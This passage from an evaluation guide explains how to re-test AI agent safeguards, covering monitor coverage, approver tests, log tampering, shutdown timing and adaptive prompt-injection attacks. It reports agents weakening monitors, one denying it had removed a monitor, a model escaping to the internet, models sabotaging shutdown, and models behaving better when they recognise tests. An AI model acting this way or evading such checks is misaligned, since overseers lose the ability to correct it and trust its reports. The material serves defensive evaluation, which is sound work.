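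The second case is realistic because people tend to leave monitors off in unusual settings. Diario TI notes that the Hugging Face incident began in cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI was running without its misalignment monitors. According to The Tribune, OpenAI now monitors every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and "most workloads" of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. A reviser needs a number instead of "most" and a list of what the monitor doesn't cover.

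Testers can get that number by comparing the monitor's list of jobs with an independent list, such as the billing records of the machines that run the model. They should include jobs that the agent starts itself. OpenAI has seen several cases where an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off, so the monitor watched the agent but not the new deployment. A simple test is to tell an agent to start a helper, have the helper carry out a planted harmful action, and see whether an alert arrives.

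Results from a developer's internal use may not apply to its customers. When OpenAI monitors use outside the company, its system pauses the conversation, where the product supports it, and shows the user what it found. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's human reviewers do not routinely receive flagged cases, so the response depends on those users and teams. A customer revising its agent's score therefore has to measure how quickly its own staff respond.

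Delay is the time between a harmful action and the response to it. In OpenAI's September incident, a model in a training run exploited an error in the network settings and reached the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is good evidence that human review can begin within about 18 minutes of an escape, but it is one case. It can't show how many escapes the monitors miss, because an unnoticed escape would not appear in the record.

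OpenAI's stated limits allow a much slower response. The company is moving towards having the reviewer check advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic at least every 30 minutes, and it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring flags a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could keep going for 90 minutes under these limits.

How quickly staff must respond depends on the harm. If an agent can wipe a company's backups in four minutes, an alert after 15 minutes prevents none of the damage, however reliable the monitor is. Testers should therefore plant each kind of harm at different times, including nights and weekends, and report the share of cases in which staff responded before the damage would have been complete. An average delay can hide the slow responses that matter most. For example, nine responses of five minutes each and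 one of three hours average 22.5 minutes.

### Give the human approver requests that should be refused

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and advises keeping human approval for consequential actions. How well this safeguard works depends on how well the approvers judge those actions, which a company can measure much as it measures a monitor's performance.

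An approval rate from ordinary records is almost useless for testing a human reviewer. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who approves everything unread approves 100%.

Testers therefore need to mix known harmful requests with the ordinary ones. For the server agent, a planted request might ask to delete a folder of "temporary files" that includes last week's backups. The reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not which requests are planted. The gate has to block a planted request even if the reviewer approves it, so that the test doesn't destroy anything.

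The testers then record how many planted requests the reviewers refuse, how many ordinary requests they wrongly refuse, and how long the reviews take. The testers repeat this at different request volumes. The figures below are invented.

| Requests per reviewer per day | Planted requests refused | Median review time | Ordinary requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 70 seconds | 2% |
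| 200 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 8 seconds | 1% |

The difference in refusals is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 51 points, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. The company can use the 90% figure in a revised score only if it limits each reviewer to about 20 requests a day. If the agent later becomes busier and the company drops the limit, this evidence no longer supports the score.

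Planted requests have to be rare, because a reviewer who sees one every few minutes will probably read more carefully than one who sees one a month. If the testers plant one request in every 200, a reviewer with 20 requests a day sees one every ten working days. Thirty planted requests then take 300 working days of reviewer time, or six weeks for a team of ten. Even at one in 200, planted requests are likely to be more common than real harmful ones, so the measured refusal rate may still be somewhat too high.

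The result also depends on what the reviewer sees. In OpenAI's October case, Astra reported that the job was complete without mentioning that it had removed the monitor, then denied removing it when the user asked. An approver who relied on the agent's description would have accepted the change. Some of the planted requests should come with a summary that omits the harmful part. Testers can show half the reviewers only this summary, and show the other half the commands or changed code as well. If the second group refuses far more of these requests, the company should change the approval screen before it hires more reviewers.

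Testers can also check whether the agent treats one approval as permission for other actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI as saying that two of its agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission" to weaken safeguards. Testers can approve one deletion and then see whether the agent deletes a similar folder without asking. If it does, the reviewers' refusal rate overstates the protection they provide, because some harmful actions never reach them. A gate that ties each approval to one exact command would prevent this.

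When a person backs up a monitor, testers should also measure how well the person catches harmful actions that the monitor missed, because the two often miss the same ones. If each catches 90% of all harmful actions, together they appear to catch 99%. But if the person catches only half of the ones the monitor missed, together they catch 95%, and five times as many harmful actions get through as the company expected.

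### Plant an event and try to find it in the logs

A test of the logs has to include an investigator as well as the log itself. It has three parts.

#### Completeness

The testers run a script that performs 500 actions the log should record, such as opening network connections, changing files and using passwords. They then count the actions logged with the right time, account and details. If there are 480, the log is 96% complete. The testers still have to check which 20 actions are missing, because a log that misses one action in 25 at random is far more useful than one that misses everything a helper agent does.

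They can also compare two independent records of real work, the agent's transcript and the network gateway's log. If the log shows a connection with no matching step in the transcript, one of the records is incomplete or the agent did something outside the recorded session. OpenAI's last monitoring layer compares transcripts with network logs in this way. In their October guidance, the US agencies recommend sending any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which would provide the second record.

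#### Tamper resistance

The testers use only the agent's own account and permissions to try to edit a log entry, delete one, turn logging off and fill the disk so that new entries fail. They record whether each attempt worked and how long it took someone to notice. It is safest to send entries immediately to a separate machine where the agent's account can add records but can't change them.

Many systems also store a fingerprint with each entry, calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it. Editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The chain alone doesn't show whether someone has deleted entries from the end, so the company needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere. Testers should try both kinds of tampering.

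They should also stop the logging service and check whether the agent keeps working. If it does, it can act without a record throughout the outage. The gate can require a successful log entry before it lets a risky action run.

#### Reconstruction

In the last part, the testers stage a harmful event, such as an agent copying dummy customer files to an outside server. They give the logs to an investigator who doesn't know what happened and ask a fixed list of questions: what the agent took, when, through which account, where it sent the files, and what else it touched. They score the answers against what they staged.

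In a hypothetical trial, investigators using the old logs answer 11 of 20 questions correctly in six hours, and with the new logs they answer 18 correctly in 90 minutes. The company can estimate from the time saved how much less damage a similar event would do, but the new logs don't change the harm rate.

The investigator should start the search from whatever would normally prompt it. In the October case involving Sol, the monitor's findings were stored, but no alert prompted anyone to look at them. If testers hand over the logs and say that something happened, the trial will measure how well people investigate, but not whether they would have started investigating.

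### Time the stop until everything has stopped

OpenAI introduced Control Room, its shutdown mechanism for research work, in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job receives an identification number when a researcher starts it. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system withdraws the permission, and the software then refuses all further requests from the job. The refusals can take up to 35 seconds to begin because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests.

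The design has a clear advantage over asking each research program to stop itself, because those programs change constantly and many teams write them, whereas only a few central pieces of software run the models. An agent also can't keep going by ignoring a stop request, because it can't choose another action without model output.

However, the 35 seconds measure the time until the model's last output, and harm can continue after that. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running after it loses access to the model. If the agent has already started a script that deletes files, the script can finish without the model.

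A drill for the server agent, with invented times, shows what to measure. The testers have the agent start a script that deletes dummy files, launch a helper agent and schedule another clean-up for 2 a.m. Then they order a stop.

| What the testers watch | Last activity after the stop order |
|---|---|
| Main agent's model output | 28 seconds |
| Helper agent's model output | 4 minutes |
| Script that was already running | 11 minutes |
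| Scheduled clean-up | Ran at 2 a.m. |

The mechanism stopped the main agent as designed, but it didn't stop the deletions. To find all four times, the testers have to watch both the model and the machines where the damage would occur. A company that got these results would need its stop order to also end running scripts, cancel scheduled jobs and revoke the agent's passwords.

The copies and helpers that an agent launches are the hardest part to check. A stop in OpenAI's Control Room applies to every model working under the same job number, so testers should find out whether each copy or helper inherits that number, gets its own or has none. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. To measure how well this works, testers can deliberately start a few models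 outside the system and time how long they keep running.

One successful drill is also not enough to establish a maximum stopping time. Even if 20 test stops all finish within 35 seconds, as many as 14% of stops could plausibly take longer. The testers should include busy periods, since OpenAI attributes the delay to how it handles a high volume of requests. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent results for Control Room under different conditions, or said how often false alerts have stopped jobs.

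Control Room also blocks all model output if the service itself fails, a design called fail-closed. At launch, OpenAI had applied this to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. Testers can check it by taking the service offline in a controlled setting. They should also record the work lost, because staff who have experienced several unnecessary shutdowns may be slower to order the next one.

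A faster stop order won't help much if people take far longer to act. In the September incident, about 18 minutes passed before a person began to review the alert. Even if that person had ordered a stop at once, the 35 seconds would have been only about 3% of the total delay. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but in an incident like that one, it would help more to send the alert sooner or let the monitor order the stop itself. OpenAI already lets some critical alerts pause work automatically.

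#### Whether the agent complies

Some stop mechanisms are only an instruction to the agent, so they work only if the agent complies. The AI safety research group Palisade tested this in May 2025 by giving models a series of maths problems and instructing them to shut down, in up to 100 runs. OpenAI's Codex Mini sabotaged the shutdown 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row*. Most of the other models complied. Palisade said o3 sabotaged the mechanism even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

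If each model had 100 runs, the 95% interval is about 7% to 20% for Codex Mini and 3% to 14% for o3, so the gap between them could be due to chance. These are also old models working on maths problems, so their rates can't be used as estimates for a current agent halfway through moving a database.

A developer can measure how often its agent obeys a stop instruction by sending the instruction at random points in ordinary jobs, including just before the agent finishes. It should count delays separately from refusals, since an agent that completes "one last step" before stopping may cause the harm in that step. It should also run the test with a stop that works from outside the agent, like Control Room. If the outside stop works every time, a 93% compliance rate is a reason to worry about the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't reduce the credit for the stop mechanism. If the instruction is the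 only stop, the mechanism fails in 7% of cases even when the monitor and the staff make no errors.

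## Re-test against attackers who adapt and agents that notice the test

A measured safety gain can disappear in deployment even when testers keep every task the same and grade every episode correctly. Attackers may change their methods once a mitigation blocks the old ones, or the agent may recognise the test and behave better there than it does for customers.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, testers run the same list of attacks before and after they add the mitigation. The result shows whether the mitigation stops those attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the mitigation, sees what it blocks, and tries something else.

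A US government experiment published in January 2025 shows how much more often attacks can succeed when they are developed for a specific model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes the experiment in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. CAISI staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated environments with user tasks and planted attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and measured success on others they had held back. Their strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time.

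The model is now too old for either figure to be useful, but the design is still good. Both measurements used the same agent, so the whole difference came from the attacks. Because the team measured success on held-back tasks, the 81% can't be the result of tailoring attacks to individual tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

This version of Sonnet had resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version. Someone who compared the two only on those attacks would have reported a large safety gain, and would have been right about those attacks.

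### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking with adaptive attacks (*The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

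Two of the defences add text to the agent's prompt that marks out or repeats the user's real request. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist known attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. Of four other defences that filter out malicious text, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

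MELON, another of the 12, relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. An automated attacker that knew nothing of the check succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of the design succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. A developer can report both figures, but should base the revised score on the 95% figure, because someone may publish, leak or guess the design.

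The automated attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, received a score for each and refined the ones that did best. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, in 100%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a case counted for the humans if any one of them succeeded, but the result is still a good reason to use people as well as software.

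The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters they could see how confident the filter was in each verdict, which a real attacker often can't. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the rates are not comparable across defences, because the team tested each defence using its original procedure. The results therefore don't show how often real attackers would succeed, but they do show that the near-zero rates depended on which attacks the designers had tried.

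### Two harmless flaws and one working attack

Testing mitigations separately can miss an attack that passes through several of them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 case in which CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses a computer for its user.

CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time.

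If the testers had stopped after their first assessment, they would have recorded an attack success rate of zero. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so the 50% success rate no longer described the product. OpenAI's account doesn't include a success rate for the repaired version. Anyone revising the score would need one from testers who had both repeated the original attack chain and tried to get around the repair.

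### Repeated attempts

An attack that works 2% of the time sounds like a small problem. But if an attacker makes 50 attempts, and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

If a mitigation cut the success rate to 0.2% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, and would need about 500 attempts to regain their earlier chance of success.

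Suppose the 2% is an average over 50 tasks, and the attack always works on one of them and never on the other 49. Fifty attempts at a randomly chosen task would then have a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, the same as a single attempt. The chance of success after 50 attempts can therefore be anywhere from 2% to 64%, depending on how independent the attempts are, and testers have to make the repeated attempts to find out.

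The table compares the results expected under independence with the results testers measured. The first row comes from CAISI's hijacking study, which repeated five kinds of harmful task 25 times each. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a test by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks.

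| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Every measured figure is below the prediction, as happens when success rates vary widely across tasks or attacks. The formula gives an upper limit for an attacker who only repeats attacks, but one who learns from each failure can exceed it.

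An average also hides which tasks the attacks work on. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Success rates differed widely between the tasks, which is another reason to calculate each kind of harm separately.

### What developers published in 2026

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports the same test with and without a mitigation, which is the kind of comparison a reviser needs. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, to try to hijack coding agents in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The mitigation was a set of probes that inspect what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction.

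| Model | Successful attempts, probes off | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios breached, probes off | Scenarios breached, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, without extended reasoning | 17.44% | 4.11% | 38 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Opus 5, with extended reasoning | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, with extended reasoning | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

For Opus 4.8, the probes cut successful attempts by 76%, which describes the protection against someone who tries once. The number of scenarios in which an attacker got through within 200 tries fell by only 32%. For Opus 5, both measures fell by more than two thirds. For Mythos 5, the probes made almost no measured difference. The number of scenarios in which the attacker got through rose from 8 to 11, which could easily be chance, but the test doesn't justify lowering that model's score.

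The test conditions helped Shade in one way and hindered it in another. Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios, while Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know their target in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. But Shade had practised against earlier models, so an attacker who could practise against Opus 5 with its probes on might have a success rate above 0.18%. Anthropic's previous system cards included results from a bounty programme in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the programme for Opus 5 was not ready when the card came out.

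In a smaller test of 14 computer-use scenarios, Opus 5 was vulnerable in one, with or without the probes. When the model used extended reasoning, the probes halved the share of attempts that succeeded, which would slow an attacker in that scenario but not stop them.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did much worse on computer use. According to VentureBeat, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If that test also had 14 scenarios, the attacks succeeded in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them, and a difference of three scenarios is too small to show that the safeguards helped.

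Results for browser agents have improved most. Safeguards cut the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. For Opus 5, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests, because by the rule of three, zero in 129 is consistent with about 2% of similar scenarios being vulnerable to the same attacker, and a different attacker might succeed in more.

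Mitigations with the same name can also differ in effect. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. With 2,200 to 3,200 attempts in each condition, the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could be due to chance, so only the improved safeguards would have justified a lower score.

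Other developers publish less. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports robustness only to known attacks, and only for connectors, which link the model to outside services.

### Designing an adaptive re-test

Suppose the developer of the server agent has added a filter that checks support tickets for planted instructions. On a fixed list of attacks, the filter lowers the attack success rate from 15% to 1%. To find out how much of this reduction would survive attackers who adapt, the developer hires ten pairs of security testers and randomly assigns five pairs to the agent without the filter and five to the agent with it. Each pair gets 40 hours.

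Both groups need the same budget of working hours, attempts, computing power and information, and the developer should publish that budget in full with the result. If only the second group could adapt, the developer would be comparing old attacks on the unprotected agent with new attacks on the protected one, and a useful filter could appear to make the agent easier to attack. The second group should have the filter's design and see its verdicts, for the reason MELON illustrates.

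The testers develop their attacks on one set of jobs, and the developer measures their success rate on another. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends the same separation for tests of capability. If the attacks succeed on 60% of the new jobs without the filter and 35% with it, the filter has reduced the success rate by 25 percentage points. The developer should use the 35% in the revised score and can give the 1% beside it as the rate for attackers who only copy known attacks.

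A developer should start the re-test from attacks that have worked on robust models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 advanced models. They breached every model at least once, though some far more often than others. Attacks that succeeded on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse wasn't true. If a developer uses attacks collected from weaker models, a low success rate may therefore only mean that the attacks were poor.

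Collections also go out of date. Anthropic has dropped one public benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Gray Swan, which ran the contest, keeps part of its attack data private and plans to add new attacks every quarter.

A person should check every success, as Nasr and colleagues did, because an attack can also fool an automated grader.

Once the builders have improved the filter against the attacks found in one round, those attacks become a fixed list, and the next round needs new ones. AISI and OpenAI worked this way from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

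Few companies can do this for every change. They could ration the effort with AISI's early testing scheme, which starts with quick automated tests, moves to one or two weeks of work that includes new attack strategies if those tests raise concern, and reserves several weeks of expert red-teaming for the most serious cases. When a successful attack could destroy all the backups, testing should continue even if a quick test finds nothing.

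### Measuring the attacker's effort

A developer could reply that a defence is worth having even if a well-funded laboratory can break it, because most attackers have fewer resources. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they would not call a defence secure if someone could break it by running a cluster of ordinary processors for 24 hours.

Both positions can be right, since they answer different questions. The developer can settle how much a defence is worth by recording the effort each attack took. In the server example, the results might look like this:

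| Pairs of testers who found a working attack | Within 8 hours | Within 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| With the filter | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Here the filter stops casual attackers and delays determined ones. Five pairs per group are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the table is more informative than a label of "robust" or "broken". The developer could add the number of attempts and alerts before the first success.

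Alerts matter because an attacker may be caught before succeeding. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.29, or 29%

An attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed if there were no bans. Using three accounts brings the chance of success back up to 64%, so the company also needs to know how easily a banned person can return.

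AISI made an argument of this kind about OpenAI's biological safeguards. By the end of the 2025 tests, finding a jailbreak that evaded all of them required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its usage monitoring would probably flag a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. AISI's testers were exempt from bans and could read the safety monitor's reasoning, so a real attacker would have had a harder time. This is decent evidence that the safeguards had become harder to break. But OpenAI published neither the number of flags nor the hours the testers spent, so nobody outside can tell how much harder, or make the same comparison with a later version.

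The argument from bans is weaker for hijacking. The attacker doesn't need an account with the developer, and one instruction planted on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. At a success rate of 0.18%, an attack that reaches 10,000 agents would hijack about 18 of them.

The effort needed to find an attack also gives less protection when attackers can share their work. If one person spends 40 hours on an attack and posts it online, the next person needs only a few minutes to use it. The developer should therefore measure how well each successful attack works on jobs and configurations its inventor never saw, and how quickly the company can block it once it becomes public.

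### How noticing a test can lower the score

Noticing a test can distort an agent's harm rate even when nobody is attacking the agent. The agent may recognize a test from made-up company names, an unusually tidy file system or a temptation that is too convenient.

Safety training can make the distortion worse. Developers often train a model on scenarios that resemble their tests and reward it for behaving well in them. The model can earn the reward by learning to avoid harm everywhere, or by learning to recognize such scenarios and avoid harm only in them. Either way, the measured harm rate falls, so the score alone can't show which one the model learned.

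The measured rate is an average over two kinds of episode:

measured harm rate = (share recognised × harm rate when recognised) + (share not recognised × harm rate when not recognised)

Suppose an agent causes harm in 1% of the tests it recognises and 15% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured harm rate is 12.2%. If training then raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 3.8%, a drop of more than two thirds, even though the agent still causes harm in 15% of the episodes it takes to be real.

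An agent's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always lower its harm rate. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave its simulated surroundings as a reason for going ahead with an attack. A reviser therefore can't assume that the true rate is higher than the measured one. It may be lower if the agent behaves recklessly because it thinks nothing is real.

The problem mostly concerns mitigations that change the model. A gate that blocks a planted deletion will block it whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested. But knowing about a gate can change how the agent behaves. For example, announcing one in the prompt led to more stopped runs.

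### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published the best-known study of this problem. They tried to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. The training cut deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from about 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

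But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers established that recognising the test itself made covert behaviour less common. A correlation alone would not have shown this, because the scenarios that looked most artificial may also have offered the least temptation. Some of the measured improvement may therefore occur only when the models think they are being tested.

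A causal link doesn't show how much of the improvement was of this kind, but the two rates set a limit. Even if all the remaining deception took place in tests that the trained model didn't recognise, the rate in those tests was at most

0.4% / share of tests not recognised

If the model recognised half of the tests, the rate in the other half was at most 0.8%, still far below 13%. If it recognised 95%, the rate in the rest could have been as high as 8%. Recognition alone could explain the whole fall only if the trained model recognised at least about 97% of the tests. That share seems high, so the training probably reduced deception in tests that the models took to be real. The effect on deception in ordinary use is less clear, because real work differs from an unrecognised test in other ways.

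The calculation depends on knowing how many tests the model recognised, and counting the cases in which it said so gives only a minimum.

### Awareness that the model doesn't write down

Findings on newer models make that count look less reliable. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models had. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about how a grader will judge its work, and that the model doesn't always put either into words.

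A fall in how often a model mentions being tested can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but other analyses by Anthropic and outside testers suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without saying so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with Anthropic that awareness isn't yet distorting the results much. He predicts that later models will recognise tests more reliably and mention them less, partly because tests will be too obvious to need reasoning about. The Mythos 5 finding fits his prediction of fewer mentions, though Sonnet 5 had a higher rate.

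Models may also be getting better at controlling what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and it is also a reason to trust counts of written remarks about being tested slightly less.

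### Make the test harder to recognise

The simplest remedy is to build tests from real work. In its early guidance, AISI suggests taking prompts directly from recorded interactions with the kind of user the test is meant to represent. The developer of the server agent could copy last month's maintenance jobs, remove customers' data and replace the backups with a harmless stand-in.

The developer can then check how realistic the result is by mixing 200 test episodes with 200 real ones and asking a model which are tests. If the model labels 70% of the tests and 10% of the real episodes as tests, it can tell them apart much of the time. If it labels about half of each as tests, it is guessing. The real episodes are essential because a model that labels every episode a test would score 100% on the tests alone. The agent's own model is the most relevant judge, although a model may easily spot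 a test when asked but fail to notice it while working.

Tests can only be so realistic. Testers can't let an agent email actual customers or delete working databases, so some part of the test is always fake, and an agent that inspects its surroundings closely may find it. Removing personal data can also leave traces that an agent could notice. Tests drawn from last month's work contain few of the rare situations that cause the worst harm, so testers have to add those, which makes the test set more artificial.

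### Measure behaviour in real use

Monitoring an agent during real work partly avoids the problem of agents noticing a test. Anthropic monitored Opus 5's use inside the company and found that it occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs).

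That figure can't be used directly as a harm rate per episode. If an average episode contained 200 completions, 0.01% of completions could affect up to 2% of episodes. The figure also counts only what the monitor caught, and Anthropic's staff may give the model different work than its customers do. The developer should correct the figure for the monitor's recall before comparing it with a test result. If the corrected rate in real use is well above the measured harm rate for the same kinds of action, the test is probably missing something, possibly because the agent recognizes that it is being tested.

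Real use is a poor place to look for severe harm, though, since the developer would have to wait for it to happen.

### Suppress the agent's awareness

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to find the pattern that appears when it recognises a test and weaken that pattern while the model runs. They should do this before and after the safety training. With invented figures, the harm rates might be:

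| | Normal run | Awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 12% |
| After training | 2% | 7% |

The harm rate falls by 8 percentage points in the normal runs but by only 5 when the researchers suppress the agent's awareness of being tested. The developer should claim only the 5-point reduction until it can explain the other 3 points.

One explanation is that interfering with a model makes it clumsier, and clumsy agents delete things by mistake. The researchers can check this by weakening an unrelated pattern by the same amount. If the trained model's harm rate then also rises to 7%, suppressing awareness did not cause the extra harm. The researchers also have to show that the suppression works, for instance by confirming that the model can no longer tell tests from real episodes. If it still can, the 7% may be too low. Most companies that deploy agents reach the model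 through a supplier's interface and can't do any of this themselves, so they would have to ask the supplier for the result.

### Set a limit on recognised tests

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not model release, but someone revising a score could use the same idea.

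The earlier formula gives one way to choose the threshold. Suppose the measured harm rate is 0.4% and the company can accept 2%. If all the harm occurred in tests the agent didn't recognise, the harm rate in those tests stays within 2% as long as they make up at least a fifth of the total. The company would then refuse to lower the score if the agent recognised more than 80% of the tests. It would also need a safety margin, because the harm rate and the recognition rate are both estimated from samples.

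A developer could meet the threshold by training a model to stop mentioning tests, whether or not it still recognises them. OpenAI's guidelines address a similar risk by hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that training doesn't reward the model for what it writes there. A company relying on a threshold should ask its supplier whether the model's reasoning was hidden in this way. If it wasn't, the company should disregard the count and judge awareness by whether the model can tell tests from real episodes.

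## Set the evidence required before a score may change

By this stage, a reviser may have a replay of an old incident, a paired comparison on new jobs, results from planted actions and a report from attackers who adapted. These differ in how much they prove, so before it sees any results, the company should decide how much proof a lower score needs, just as the testers fix their rules before the first run.

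### Write down the burden of proof first

For the server agent, the testers have already written down what counts as harm and how far the harm rate must fall to justify a lower score. The company adds which kind of test it will accept for each score, which result takes priority if two conflict, and who will judge the results. The judge should not be one of the monitor's builders. Suppose the monitor cuts harm by 70% on unseen jobs, but in an adaptive test, a tester who knows its design gets past it in an afternoon. If the company has already decided to use the adaptive test to score stolen data and the unseen jobs to score accidental deletions, nobody can pick the more flattering result.

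Raising a risk score should take less evidence than lowering it. One confirmed case of wiped backups proves that the agent can wipe them, but even hundreds of clean runs can't prove that it never will. OpenAI applies a similar rule to capabilities. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

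The equivalent rule for mitigations is to assume that a new control has no effect until a test shows otherwise. A company that follows this rule will overstate the risk of some agents. That is acceptable when a mistake could permanently destroy data, but hard to justify when the worst outcome is a misnamed file.

### A ladder of evidence

The ladder below ranks the evidence for a mitigation from weakest to strongest, using the server agent's monitor and gate as the example. It is an original synthesis, not a published standard.

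| Rung | Evidence | Revision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Described | A design document explains how the gate will hold deletions | None |
| 2. Installed and working | A planted deletion raises an alert, and the gate holds it | None, but the company can list the monitor as present |
| 3. Effective on known cases | In a replay, the gate stops the deletions from past incidents | A statement about those incidents only |
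| 4. Effective on unseen cases | Harm falls on jobs the builders never saw | A lower harm rate on similar jobs, if nobody is trying to get round the monitor |
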